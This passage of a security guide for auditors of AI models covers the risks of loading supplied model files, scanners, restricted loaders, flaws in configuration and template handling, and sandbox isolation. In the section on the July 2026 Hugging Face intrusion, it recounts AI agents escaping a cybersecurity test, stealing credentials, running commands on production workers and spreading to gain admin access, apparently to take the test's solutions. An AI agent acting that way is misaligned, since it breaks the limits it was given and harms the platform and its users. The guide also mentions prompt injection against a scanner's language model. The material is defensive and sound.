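Even a complete fix protects only those who install it. Digregorio and colleagues found that Keras 3.9.0, which included security fixes, was the most downloaded version in the three weeks after its release, but the second and third most downloaded dated from 2023 and had 1.1 million and 900,000 downloads. Downloads only roughly indicate how many people run each version. An auditor may well install an old version on purpose, because the supplier's instructions specify it or a published result depends on it. Reading security notices isn't enough to judge an old version, since Keras's developers had also fixed some weaknesses in safe mode without announcing them.

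### How security labels affect trust

Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed how people respond to these features. They recruited participants through social media and direct contact, without telling them the survey was about security. Of the 62 people who finished it, 53 had loaded or shared models, and the results cover only those 53. Nine of them named cybersecurity as their main field.

Each participant saw short loading scripts and rated how comfortable they would be running them, from 1 to 10. Two scripts used Keras and differed only in whether safe mode was on. Two others used PyTorch, one with weights-only loading and one without.

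| Setting | Average comfort, off | Average comfort, on | Worried about hostile code, off | Worried about hostile code, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keras safe mode | 4.5 | 7.8 | 44 of 53 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch weights-only loading | 5.9 | 7.0 | 28 of 53 | 13 of 53 |

Keras safe mode reassured people far more than weights-only loading did, although safe mode has to allow a much wider range of objects. Four of the eight people who still worried with safe mode on were cybersecurity specialists. The researchers suggest that the name "safe mode" may explain some of the difference. Participants also knew that weights-only loading would require them to get the model's code separately, and they may have seen this as another risk.

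Thirty-nine of the 53 also said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a platform with built-in scanners, such as Hugging Face. With the company's permission, the researchers uploaded files that exploited the six flaws they had found. Hugging Face labelled two of the files "Safe" because none of its scanners supported the Skops format.

The survey is small, and its authors call the results indicative. It also measured what people said about a script, which may differ from what they do at work. Seeing both versions of a script could have drawn participants' attention to the one setting that changed. But the effect for safe mode is large, and an auditing team could easily make the same mistake by recording "loaded in safe mode" as if that guaranteed safety.

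### What a weights-only format can and cannot guarantee

Digregorio and colleagues conclude that the file format alone cannot guarantee safe loading. JSON is only data, but Keras and Skops use it to describe Python objects, which they build when they load the model. Their security therefore depends on the checks they make during loading. A format that can describe more kinds of model requires more checking, so its developers are more likely to have missed something.

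The six flaws support this argument well for formats that restore complete models, but much less for formats that store only weights, because the researchers did not look for flaws in safetensors. A safetensors file consists mainly of arrays of numbers, preceded by a header that lists each array's name, number type, dimensions and position. The loader has no reason to look up functions named in the file. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes the format as pure data with no embedded executable logic, and *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) states that its design prevents code execution entirely. Kellas and colleagues add that it has passed independent security audits.

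Safetensors is safer than pickle, because a pickle file can run an attacker's code without exploiting a programming error. A malformed safetensors file could still exploit an error in the software that reads it, but the developers can fix such an error without removing anything honest users need.

Safetensors helps most when the auditor can get the architecture's code from a trusted source. Transformers and vLLM, two widely used libraries for running language models, both read safetensors files directly. If the library already supports the architecture, the auditor doesn't need any code from the supplier. If the model has a new architecture and comes with its own Python files, those files can run hostile code even if the weights are safe. Digregorio and colleagues likewise point out that with any weights-only option, safety still depends on whoever provides the rest of the model.

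An auditor should ask for a model that is stored as safetensors and runs on an established library. The auditor should also check which files the library opens, because many repositories keep an old pickle copy beside the safetensors version. Kellas and colleagues counted 1.7 billion monthly downloads from repositories that offered both. If the supplier provides only pickle, the auditor needs a restricted loader or an isolated machine, and preferably both.

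## Scanning model files and loading them under restrictions

When a supplier offers only a pickle file, the auditor can scan it for dangerous instructions, open it with a restricted loader, or do both. If the scanner raises a false alarm, the auditor has to investigate but can still open the file afterward, whereas a restricted loader that wrongly refuses a file leaves the auditor without a working model.

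### Scanners that check names against a list

Most scanners check the names of the functions that a file imports against a denylist of forbidden functions, an allowlist of permitted ones, or both. Qin and colleagues tested three open-source scanners. ModelScan relies mainly on a denylist, Fickling uses an allowlist, and PickleScan, which Hugging Face runs on the files it hosts, combines the two.

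A denylist misses any dangerous function that its developers overlooked. When Kellas and colleagues ran ModelScan on 84 malicious files, it missed nine, five of them because the functions they used were not on its list. An allowlist catches unfamiliar functions but also flags many harmless models, because they often need library functions that are not on the list.

A function's name also doesn't show how the file uses it. Python's built-in `getattr`, for example, fetches a named part of an object. Models from the YOLO family, which detect objects in images, use it to restore one of their components, but an attacker could use it too. Hugging Face had valid scan results for 8,859 popular files and labelled 5,840 of them "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Qin and colleagues inspected the 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found no attacks. Most were YOLO models that used `getattr` legitimately.

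Some scanners' reports help more with such an inspection than others. PickleScan's report lists the file, the dangerous function and the number of infected files, as shown in the example in *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*, a page on PyPI, the index of Python packages. Fickling instead translates the pickle into readable Python. According to its PyPI page, this is safe with malicious files because Fickling works out what the instructions would do without running them. An auditor who reads Python can learn more from this output, although the important lines may be hard to find among routine steps.

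### Why published error rates disagree

The same scanner can perform very well in one study and very poorly in another. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) tested scanners on its own set of 727 files, 79 of them malicious, and on the files that Kellas and colleagues had collected to test a restricted loader called PickleBall. Qin and colleagues built PickleBench, a benchmark of 959 benign and 92 malicious files, about a third of them from the PickleBall collection. Each cell below gives the share of malicious files that the scanner caught, then the share of benign files that it wrongly flagged.

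| Scanner | SafePickle's own files | PickleBall files, SafePickle study | PickleBall files, PickleBall study | PickleBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 97.5%; 100% | 97.2%; 7.5% | Not tested | 100%; 28.7% |
| ModelScan | 100%; 100% | 100%; 100% | 89.3%; 6.3% | 91.6%; 4.9% |
| Fickling | 57.1%; 14.3% | 88.2%; 42.9% | Not tested | 98.8%; 99.5% |

In two studies of nearly the same collection, ModelScan wrongly flagged 6.3% of benign files in one and all of them in the other. The two teams probably set up the tool or read its output differently. Different software versions may also explain some of the variation, since piwheels' *picklescan* lists 19 releases of PickleScan between March 2025 and March 2026.

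Fickling's developers report far better results than Qin and colleagues do. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) reports that the tool caught 100% of malicious files and correctly cleared 99% of safe ones. That test used an allowlist written for machine-learning files after manually reviewing code, whereas Qin and colleagues attribute their 99.5% to a default list that permits only a few built-in functions. The developers also made their malicious files by inserting attacks into clean ones, so the test is weak evidence of how well Fickling catches attacks written by other people.

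The PickleBench figures leave out files that a scanner failed to process. ModelScan finished only 833 of the 1,051 files, and all three scanners failed to process the same seven malicious files. If failed scans count as misses, ModelScan caught 76 of the 92 malicious files, or 83%. An auditor should therefore treat a failed scan as an alert.

In a preliminary study, Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan wrongly flagged 177 of 706 benign files (25.1%). The sample included the 21 files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe", which raised the rate. Among the other files PickleScan could process, the rate was 22.8%.

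### A classifier that learns from examples

SafePickle replaces the list with a classifier, a program trained on labelled examples to sort files. It counts how often each type of pickle instruction occurs in a file and divides by the total number of instructions, so that large and small files are comparable. It then classifies the file as benign or malicious based on these proportions, without using the names of the functions.

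The best version of SafePickle caught 87.5% of the malicious files in a test on the team's own collection and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the benign ones. Ohayon and colleagues report an F1 score of 90.0%, against 62.8% for the best older scanner. F1 combines the share of malicious files caught with the share of alerts that are real. The comparison overstates SafePickle's lead, because its score appears to average separate results for malicious and benign files, while the older scanners' scores count only malicious ones. Calculated the same way as theirs, SafePickle's score would be about 82%, which is still the best in that test.

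The classifier did much worse on files from outside its developers' collection. After training on that collection, it caught 93.0% of the malicious files in the PickleBall collection but cleared only 60.8% of the benign ones. PickleScan did better on both measures. SafePickle detected all nine files that its developers recreated from a published study of ways to evade existing scanners, but they have not yet tested how well it resists deliberate manipulation of the proportions it relies on. They have published their data but not their code, so an auditor would have to rebuild the tool. It takes less than a thousandth of a second per file, which is useful for a platform with millions of files but matters little to someone auditing one model.

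### Following what a file does with each function

DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues developed, tries to establish how a file uses the functions it imports:

1. The machine-learning library that would normally load the model finds the pickle data inside the file. DITTO takes over before Python starts to run the pickle's instructions.
2. DITTO emulates the pickle machine. It works through the routine steps, but replaces any risky import, call or alteration with a placeholder that records the operation and its inputs. If a later step uses the placeholder, DITTO records that link too.
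3. DITTO starts from the risky operations, traces back the steps they depend on and discards the rest. A language model then reads what remains, explains how the file uses each risky function and labels the file "likely benign" or "likely malicious".

For one malicious model on Hugging Face, this reduced 258 recorded steps to two. The file imported a function that runs text as Python code, then called it on text the attacker had supplied. On average, the third step removes 89% of the material before the language model receives it. Without this reduction, false alarms on PickleBench rose from seven to 50.

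With the reduction in place, DITTO processed every file and caught all 92 malicious ones. Over three runs it averaged seven false alarms among the 959 benign files, or 0.7%. It took 4.2 seconds per file, compared with about 0.2 seconds for the older scanners.

These results depend heavily on the language model, which was DeepSeek-V4-Flash by default. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, DITTO made no errors, but with GPT-4.1 nano it missed 24 of the malicious files. Those 24 were harmless demonstrations that, for example, ran a command to print a message. An auditor would still want to know about them, because a legitimate model file doesn't need to run operating-system commands.

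Qin and colleagues also examined all 20 false alarms from the three runs. In seven, the language model described the file as benign but flagged it anyway. In the other 13, it had too little context to rule out an attack and flagged the file as a precaution. DITTO's report includes the recorded steps, so the auditor can check a verdict without analysing the whole file again.

Using a language model also brings new risks. Text from the file reaches the language model, so an attacker could try prompt injection. DITTO recognised such an attack in a preliminary test, but the researchers accept that a more sophisticated one might succeed. By default, DITTO also sends the extracted steps to a cloud service, which could breach a confidentiality agreement about an unreleased model. An auditor could run a different language model locally, but would have to test it first, because one of the alternatives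 performed badly.

### How many alerts are real

Suppose an auditor scans 1,000 pickle files, five of which are malicious, and the scanner catches all five. With a false-alarm rate of 25.1%, it also flags about 250 of the 995 harmless files, so only five of 255 alerts (2%) are real. With a rate of 0.7%, it flags about seven harmless files, so five of 12 alerts (42%) are real. If each alert takes half an hour to investigate, the auditor spends more than 127 hours on alerts at the higher rate and six hours at the lower one.

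In general, if *p* is the share of files that are malicious, *d* the share of those that the scanner catches, and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

share of alerts that are real = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When malicious files are rare, the result depends mostly on *f*. If only one file in 1,000 were malicious, even DITTO's rate would produce about seven false alarms for each real one. Similarly, if an auditor checking a single file starts from a 0.5% chance that it is malicious, an alert at the first rate raises that chance to 2%, while an alert at the second raises it to 42%.

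The assumption that the scanner catches everything is optimistic. A scanner that misses 3% of malicious files would still catch 92 out of 92 about 6% of the time (0.97^92 ≈ 0.06). With no misses in 92 files, the usual 95% upper limit on the miss rate is 3.2%. Running the scanner three times on the same files doesn't lower this limit.

That limit also holds only if the 92 files are a random sample of the attacks an auditor might face, and they are not. They come from past discoveries and researchers' own demonstrations. An attacker can test a new file against public scanners before sending it, so the miss rate against a determined supplier could be far above 3%.

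### PyTorch's weights-only mode

Restricted loaders rely less than scanners on recognising attacks. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2026) explains that weights-only mode permits only the functions and classes needed to rebuild arrays of weights and some simple types, and prevents the file from importing anything new while it loads. PyTorch has used this mode by default since version 2.6, unless the calling program chooses another setting or supplies its own pickle module.

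If a file needs anything else, PyTorch stops loading it. The user can then turn the restriction off or approve the function or class by name. PyTorch advises users to do either only if they trust what they are allowing, and an auditor usually has no grounds to trust the whole file. A separate command lists the unapproved functions and classes without loading the file, so the auditor can look each one up first. The list can be incomplete because some types are created only during loading.

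Some libraries turn the protection off. The text-processing library flair does so because its models need functions that PyTorch doesn't permit. An auditor can override the setting in a library's code by setting the environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD` to 1. The model may then fail to load, but the auditor will at least know that the library had tried to load it without restrictions.

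Weights-only mode has had serious flaws. In version 2.5.1 and earlier, a model could run commands despite the restriction, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-32434 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database. Version 2.6.0 fixed this flaw, which INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32434* (April 2025) rates 9.3 out of 10 for severity. NVD's *CVE-2026-24747 Detail* describes a later flaw that let a malicious file corrupt memory and potentially run code. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) lists 27 January as that flaw's publication date and 2.10.0 as the version that fixed it.

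An auditor should therefore use at least PyTorch 2.10.0 and check for newer fixes. PyTorch still warns that memory corruption may be possible and that restricted loading doesn't stop a file from crashing or overloading the machine. Even a file that loads safely can produce unexpected objects that cause damage when other code uses them.

The restriction also blocks many legitimate models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered models only in pickle format, and found that 219 of them (15.4%) contained at least one file that weights-only mode would block. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month.

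### PickleBall and rules for each library

PickleBall is a restricted loader designed to accept more of the harmless models by using a different allowlist for each library. It analyses the library's source code, starting from the class that defines the model, to find which types of object the model can contain and which functions Python needs to restore them. It then writes a policy that lists the functions and classes the model file may import, and the smaller set it may call. The auditor can generate this policy before opening the supplier's file. In tests, this took a median of 14 seconds.

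PickleBall then replaces Python's normal pickle loader and enforces the policy. If a file imports something forbidden, PickleBall inserts a harmless placeholder and continues. It raises an error only if the file or the program later tries to use the placeholder. This helps when a model contains leftover training records that aren't needed to run it. Enforcement adds a median of less than 2% to loading time.

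Kellas and colleagues tested both loaders on 252 benign models from 16 libraries. They counted a PickleBall load as a success only if the model gave the same answer as it did when loaded without restrictions.

| Library | Models | Loaded by weights-only mode | Loaded by PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| flair (text) | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote (audio) | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 (images) | 12 | 0 | 4 |
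| YOLOv11 (images) | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| MeloTTS (speech) | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Eleven others | 149 | 149 | 149 |
| Total | 252 | 157 | 201 |

PickleBall failed to load 51 of the models (20.2%), compared with 95 (37.7%) for weights-only mode. Its advantage came entirely from four libraries, and it still failed to load most YOLO models, partly because their files refer to the same function by different names. It did worse than weights-only mode on MeloTTS because two models opened a second pickle file while running that needed a forbidden function.

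Both loaders stopped all 84 malicious files. Qin and colleagues later inspected one of these files, ran it in a sandbox, and judged it harmless, but that hardly affects the result. The main evidence for a restricted loader is its design, since it blocks a forbidden function even if no one has seen the attack before.

The permitted functions could still be dangerous in combination. PickleBall's policies allowed between 767 and 1,816 imports per library, although the models the team examined used between three and 63. The lists of permitted calls were much shorter, with 61 to 64 entries. Kellas and colleagues knew of no attack that used only permitted functions, but they did not rule one out.

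PickleBall also assumes that the library is trustworthy. Ohayon and colleagues point out that if someone has tampered with the library, the policy will permit the attacker's functions. An auditor should therefore not use PickleBall with a library that the supplier wrote for the model, unless someone has reviewed the code. Setting it up can also take effort. The researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries before their tool could analyse it.

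### An order of preference

1. Refuse the format and ask for safetensors. PyTorch's *SECURITY.md* supports this request by recommending that developers distribute weights and code separately.

2. Convert the file in a disposable machine. If the supplier has only pickle, the auditor can open it on a machine that holds nothing valuable, save the weights as safetensors, copy out only the new file and destroy the machine. Each supplier's files need a fresh machine. The Hacker News relays a finding by the security company HiddenLayer that a malicious model could take over Hugging Face's conversion service and then tamper with other models submitted to it. A hostile file could also change the weights during conversion, so the auditor should record the new file's hash and state in the report that the results apply to that version. People who download the original pickle are still exposed to any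 code in it.

3. Load the file under restrictions. Some models don't survive conversion, for example because they depend on objects that safetensors cannot store. The auditor should try weights-only mode first, then PickleBall if the library is trustworthy. Both belong on an isolated machine, given the flaws in weights-only mode. If the auditor uses a restricted loader for the conversion as well, an attack has to get past the loader before it can reach even the disposable machine.

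4. Scan the file as a supplement. An alert can justify rejecting a file or asking the supplier why it needs a particular function. A clean scan is weaker evidence, and the auditor should keep the isolation and the restricted loader in place after one.

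## Configuration files, templates, custom code and datasets that come with a model

Converting a model to safetensors removes any code hidden in its weights, but the auditor's software still has to handle the configuration, the chat template and any custom code. Separate software loads test data from the supplier. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found serious flaws in how widely used tools handle these parts.

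### Configuration files and the remote-code setting

Most entries in a configuration file are plain values, such as the number of layers. But some name software, such as the class the library should construct or the repository that contains the code. If the library acts on such a name without checking it, whoever wrote the configuration decides what code runs on the auditor's machine.

The configuration library hydra-core had the simplest form of this flaw. According to SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-68508*, one of its functions calls any Python function that a configuration file names, with inputs from the same file. An auditing script that passes a supplier's metadata to that function is about as exposed as one that opens a pickle.

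The `trust_remote_code` setting in Transformers controls whether the library may run Python files from a model's repository. The security company Penligent reports that the setting is off by default and that the documentation advises turning it on only for trusted repositories whose code the user has read.

Leaving the setting off has not always protected users. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2289* (2026) describes how one field in a configuration file could make Transformers download code from an attacker's repository and run it with all the user's permissions, without any warning. OSV lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. Pluto Security, the company that found the flaw, reports in *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* that it affected only versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and only if the user had also installed a package called kernels. This narrower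 range is more plausible because Pluto Security identifies the release that introduced the vulnerable code. Even so, users were exposed for about six months, until March 2026.

Another flaw let the supplier override the user's `trust_remote_code` setting. OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) concerns LightGlue, a model that matches points between images. When Transformers 5.2.0 loaded a LightGlue model, it applied the value from the supplier's configuration file to the model's components, even if the user had turned remote code off. The entry lists model evaluation workers among the systems at risk.

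vLLM, which also relies on this setting, had three flaws of the same class:

- OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2015* (2026) describes support code for one Nvidia model that fetched and ran whatever class the configuration named.
- OSV's *GHSA-2pc9-4j83-qjmr* (2026) describes how vLLM ran a repository's code at startup, while working out which type of model it had to load, without checking the setting.
- OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026) describes how the code for two models, one from Nvidia's Nemotron family and the other Kimi K2.5, always switched remote code on for some components.

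The fixes for the first two flaws did not remove the third because it was in a different part of the program. Each new architecture can bring its own loading code, whose developer can again forget to apply the remote-code setting. The auditor should leave remote code off but still load the model on an isolated machine.

### Chat templates

Chat templates commonly use Jinja, a template language with loops, conditions and expressions. An expression can call methods of the Python objects it receives, and a hostile template may use these methods to reach the rest of the system. Jinja therefore has a sandboxed mode that blocks dangerous calls.

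According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1471* (2026), this mode had its own flaw, which let an attacker who controlled a template break out of the sandbox and run any Python code. The sandbox checked direct uses of a risky function but missed an indirect way to obtain it. The fix applies the same checks to the indirect route, according to the original March 2025 advisory carried by CIRCL (2025). The flaw affected only programs that run untrusted templates, which include an auditor's software when it uses a supplier's chat template.

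llama.cpp, a program that runs GGUF models, has its own template parser written in C++, so a template has no Python functions to reach. It can still contain errors. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18581* (2026) reports that a malformed template could crash the parser, and that the developers had not responded to the report by August. The entry rates the flaw as low severity. For an auditor, a crash would probably cost some time and an interrupted run.

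A template can also falsify a result without exploiting any software flaw, by adding instructions to the conversation that the auditor didn't write. Updating the software doesn't prevent this, so the auditor has to read the template.

### Tokenizers and native parsers

An inference server is a program that loads a model and answers requests to it. Many of these programs read model files with native code, usually written in C or C++ for speed. If this code reserves too little memory for the data it reads, the data spills into neighbouring memory and can overwrite values the program relies on. This error is called a buffer overflow, and an attacker who controls the data can sometimes use it to run code.

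Two advisories from June 2025 report overflows in llama.cpp's tokenizer. The overflow in OSV's *CVE-2025-49847* (2025) happened while the program loaded the model's vocabulary, the list of text pieces that the tokenizer recognises. The one in OSV's *CVE-2025-52566* (2025) was in the code that splits text into those pieces, where the program compared two sizes incorrectly.

The arrays of weights caused similar trouble. A GGUF file gives the dimensions of each array, and llama.cpp uses them to calculate how much memory the array needs. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026) explains that certain dimensions produced a number too large for the program to store, so it wrapped around to a small one. The program could then calculate 4 megabytes for an array that needed exabytes. The security company Intruder lists another overflow in the code that reads GGUF files, in areas that an earlier fix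 had missed.

### Test data and evaluation tools

A supplier may also send sample inputs, a benchmark or the data behind a published score. Many auditors would open these with Hugging Face's `datasets` library. OSV's *CVE-2026-66007* reports that versions up to 5.0.0 did not properly check the file names in a dataset's metadata. A name could point outside the dataset's folder to any file that the auditor's account could read. When the user saved or uploaded the dataset, the library copied that file into it. OSV's *CVE-2026-65010* (2026) describes a second flaw, in which unpacking an archive could write files outside the intended folder. An attacker first had to plant links on the same machine, so this flaw matters mostly on shared servers.

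HDF5, a format for scientific data that Keras also uses for weights, lets one file refer to data stored in another. GCVE's *GHSA-3M4Q-JMJ6-R34Q* (2026) describes how a malicious weights file could use this feature to make Keras read any file that the user could read on the machine. Keras loaded the contents as weights, which could then leak through the model's answers or a re-saved copy. Safe mode gave no protection because it checks only how Keras rebuilds objects. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-12480* explains that the first fix missed virtual datasets, another HDF5 feature that draws data from other files.

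Evaluation tools have had flaws too. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox tests how well models withstand manipulated inputs. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-31228* (2026), one of its components took the names of two training settings as text and ran that text as Python code. The flaw affects versions up to 1.20.1.

An auditor might use a conversion tool to get rid of a dangerous format, but the tool can itself run hostile code. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers SEW convert_config Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) reports that a Transformers tool for converting a type of speech model could run code from a malicious file. The vendor rejected the report in November 2025, and the Zero Day Initiative published it the following month without a fix. This is another reason to convert files only on a disposable machine.

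### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a service that opens the datasets its users upload and returns their contents through an API. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that had escaped from a cybersecurity test attacked this service. Hugging Face's technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), concludes that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. Its summary, which Schneier on Security quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), traces the break-in to two weaknesses in one data loader.

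The first weakness exposed files on Hugging Face's own servers. On 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset whose HDF5 file referred to such files. A worker, one of the programs that process datasets, opened them with its own permissions and returned their contents, which included credentials for the production environment. OpenAI states in its technical report that the agent ran no operating-system commands at this stage.

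The second weakness was that the loader evaluated Jinja expressions in a dataset's configuration without a sandbox, so a hostile expression could run commands on the worker. One agent checked that this would work, and an agent used it soon afterwards. The agents then installed a small control program on more workers. The program fetched new commands every five seconds from a public dataset on Hugging Face. By OpenAI's count, its agents ran code on 41 production workers.

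Hugging Face's first public account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, differs on one point, saying that both weaknesses allowed code to run. The timeline published 11 days later describes the first weakness as a way to read files, as does OpenAI's report. The later version is more reliable because Hugging Face had by then reconstructed the attack from the agents' logs.

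The agents moved from a single worker to administrator access in several clusters (groups of servers managed together) in under 13 hours. They also downloaded four private code repositories. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) breaks down the about 17,600 recorded actions by day, with 7,677 on 11 July.

The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with the test. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets, and it checked that its published software packages were clean. The intrusion therefore gives auditors no known reason to distrust models they downloaded from the platform that month, although this conclusion rests mainly on the company's own investigation.

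Hugging Face has since closed the paths that let datasets run code. It also rebuilt the compromised servers, replaced the affected credentials and tightened the rules on what may run in its clusters. The agents had spread over a weekend, and serious alerts now reach staff within minutes on any day. Heber (2026), director of the HDF Group, which maintains HDF5, adds that Hugging Face changed how its software handles references to outside files.

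The HDF Group did not change HDF5 in response, because the feature had worked as documented. The HDF Group's *HDF5 and the Hugging Face incident* calls the attack a "confused deputy" problem, meaning that an outsider got a trusted program to misuse its permissions. The Keras advisory had described the same danger almost five months earlier and treated it as a flaw in Keras. An auditor who reads only the advisories for their own software could easily miss such a warning. Heber favours a mode for untrusted files that would block access to outside files by default, but until HDF5 has one, each program that opens these files needs its own check.

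skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* reproduces a passage in which Hugging Face writes that a capable human could have found the same weaknesses. Besides unsafe dataset processing, Hugging Face lists overly broad access, long-lived credentials and an exposed cloud metadata service, an internal service from which programs on a rented server can get temporary credentials. The two flaws in the data loader let the agents into the workers, and these other weaknesses help explain how they got much further.

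### Handling a supplier's files

An auditor who opens a supplier's test data is in much the same position as Hugging Face's worker, because the auditor's software reads an untrusted file with the auditor's permissions. Stolen data can get out even if the auditor doesn't run a public service. For example, a hostile dataset could copy an access key into a test question, and the supplier would receive the key when the auditor sent that question to the supplier's API.

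The safest place to process supplied data is therefore a machine with no credentials, no other clients' files and no access to cloud metadata. As with a pickle file, the auditor can convert the data there, in this case to a simple text format, and inspect the result before copying it out. For HDF5, the HDF Group recommends finding references to outside files without following them, and rejecting any that the work doesn't require.

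The auditor should also pin versions, i.e. fix the exact release of each library and the exact revision of the supplier's repository. Otherwise the supplier could change a file between the review and the test. The pinned releases need to include the known fixes:

| Software | Class of flaw | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers | Configuration makes the library download and run code | 5.3.0 |
| Transformers | Configuration overrides the remote-code setting | Only 5.2.0 listed as affected |
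| vLLM | Supplier's code runs despite the setting | 0.11.1, 0.14.0 and 0.18.0 for the three flaws |
| Jinja | Template escapes the sandbox | 3.1.6 |
| llama.cpp | Buffer overflows in the tokenizer | b5662 and b5721 |
| llama.cpp | Buffer overflows when reading GGUF files | b7824 and b8146 |
| Keras | Weights file reads other local files | 3.12.2 and 3.14.1, including the second fix |
| `datasets` | Dataset reads or writes files outside its folder | Two changes to the code after 5.0.0 |

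Pinning the supplier's repository doesn't cover a second repository that the configuration names. To deal with this, the auditor can download and review all the files, then load the model with no internet connection. With the Transformers flaw that Pluto Security found, this would have stopped the library from fetching the attacker's code.

If a model won't load with remote code off and the supplier has no version for an established library, someone has to read the custom code, including any other files it imports, and find out why any of it opens network connections, starts programs or touches files outside the model's folder. A language model can help with a long codebase, but a commercial model's safety filters may block the request. This happened to Hugging Face when it tried to analyse the agents' commands with commercial models, so it used GLM-5.2 on its own servers, which also kept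 the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. An auditor could set up a local model for this in advance.

If the library already supports the model's architecture, the auditor can often rebuild the configuration by hand. The auditor starts from the library's own configuration for that architecture, copies in plain values such as the number of layers, and leaves out every field that names code or a repository. Comparing early results with published ones can then reveal a wrong value or a problem with a replacement chat template. Rebuilding is easier with a safetensors copy than with GGUF, which puts everything in one file.

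## Isolating the machine on which the model runs

Checking the supplier's files does not protect against commands the model writes during an agentic test, so the auditor also has to decide where those commands run and what they can access.

### Where the parts of an audit run

The model's weights are on an inference server, usually a machine with graphics processors (GPUs). The main danger to this server comes from the supplier's files. A sandbox executes the model's tool calls, which are requests to run a command or use another tool. The evaluation's main process connects the server and the sandbox. It sends the questions, passes on the tool calls and records the results. This process is the most valuable target because it often holds access keys, test answers and logs.

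The inference server only generates text, so a command in the model's answer has no effect until another program executes it. With remote access, the supplier runs the inference server, and the auditor only has to protect the main process and the sandbox. An auditor who hosts the model should put the inference server, main process and sandbox on separate machines, or at least in separate virtual machines. Otherwise, malicious code in the model file could rewrite the scores, and an agent that escaped from the sandbox could tamper with the weights.

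In Inspect, UK AISI's testing software, this separation depends on how the auditor writes the tools. UK AISI's *Sandboxing* explains that tool calls run in the main process even if the task has a sandbox, and only the work a tool sends through Inspect's `sandbox()` function runs inside it. Inspect's standard tools for shell commands and Python do this, but a custom tool does so only if the auditor writes it that way. For example, if an auditor writes a tool that uses ordinary Python to open whatever file the model names, the model can read files on the evaluation machine.

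Inspect also has a "local" option, which runs commands on the evaluation machine itself. UK AISI's *Sandboxes* advises using it only when the whole evaluation already runs inside another sandbox. Hawk, the platform METR built on Inspect, does not allow the option. METR's *Isolation Levels* explains that the commands would have access to the main process's credentials and files. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* says that Hawk's main process makes all calls to the model, and that the sandbox has neither a key nor the address of the service that forwards those calls.

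Results still have to travel back from the sandbox, and UK AISI warned in August 2025 that agents might one day use this route to attack Inspect's own Python code. Even without an attack, a scorer may judge an incomplete result, because Inspect's built-in sandboxes keep only the last 10 MB of a command's output and can still report that the command succeeded.

### What each layer of isolation relies on

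The kernel is the core of an operating system, which controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. Programs request files, memory or network connections from it through system calls. An attacker who takes over a kernel controls everything that runs on it, so the main difference between types of isolation is which kernel receives the model's system calls.

| Type of isolation | Where system calls go | What the protection relies on |
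|---|---|---|
| Process limits | The host's kernel, after a filter | The filter's rules and the host's kernel |
| Container | The host's kernel | The container's settings and the host's kernel |
| Container with an intercepting kernel, such as gVisor | A substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program | The substitute kernel and the limits around it |
| Micro virtual machine, such as Firecracker | A kernel of its own | A small program that runs the virtual machine, plus the host's and processor's support for it |
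| Full virtual machine | A kernel of its own | The same, with more emulated devices and more code |
| Separate hardware | A kernel on another computer | The network, management connections and a reliable wipe between uses |

Process limits are the quickest option. *Sandlock* (2026) describes a tool of this type that is designed to start in under 10 milliseconds. According to the paper, a container or micro virtual machine can add too much overhead to a Python call that lasts only 50 milliseconds. However, every system call that these limits permit still reaches the host's kernel.

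Containers package a program with its own files and restrict what it can see, but they all share one kernel. *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out that a kernel bug in one container affects all of them. An auditor can also undo the separation by giving a container too many privileges. Docker's *Isolation layers* reports that the company, which makes the best-known container software, now runs coding agents in micro virtual machines with separate kernels.

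With gVisor, an attack written for the host's kernel reaches a different kernel instead. gVisor slows programs down, and *Sandlock* notes compatibility problems with software-building tools that depend on the details of system calls.

A model that takes over the whole kernel of a micro virtual machine is still confined to that machine. *SideKernel* (2026) points out that it would next have to break out of the program that runs the virtual machine. Firecracker, which Amazon uses to run customers' code, keeps that program small by emulating only a few devices, and starts a machine in a few hundred milliseconds at most. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) compared five products and found clear architectural differences between containers, intercepting kernels and micro virtual machines, but not between products of the same type. An auditor should therefore choose a type before comparing products.

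### SandboxEscapeBench

On 23 March 2026, UK AISI introduced SandboxEscapeBench, a public test of whether models can break out of containers. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes 18 scenarios. Four involve orchestration, the software that manages groups of containers. Eight involve the runtime, which starts and configures each container, and six involve the kernel. Each scenario contains a documented type of weakness, included deliberately.

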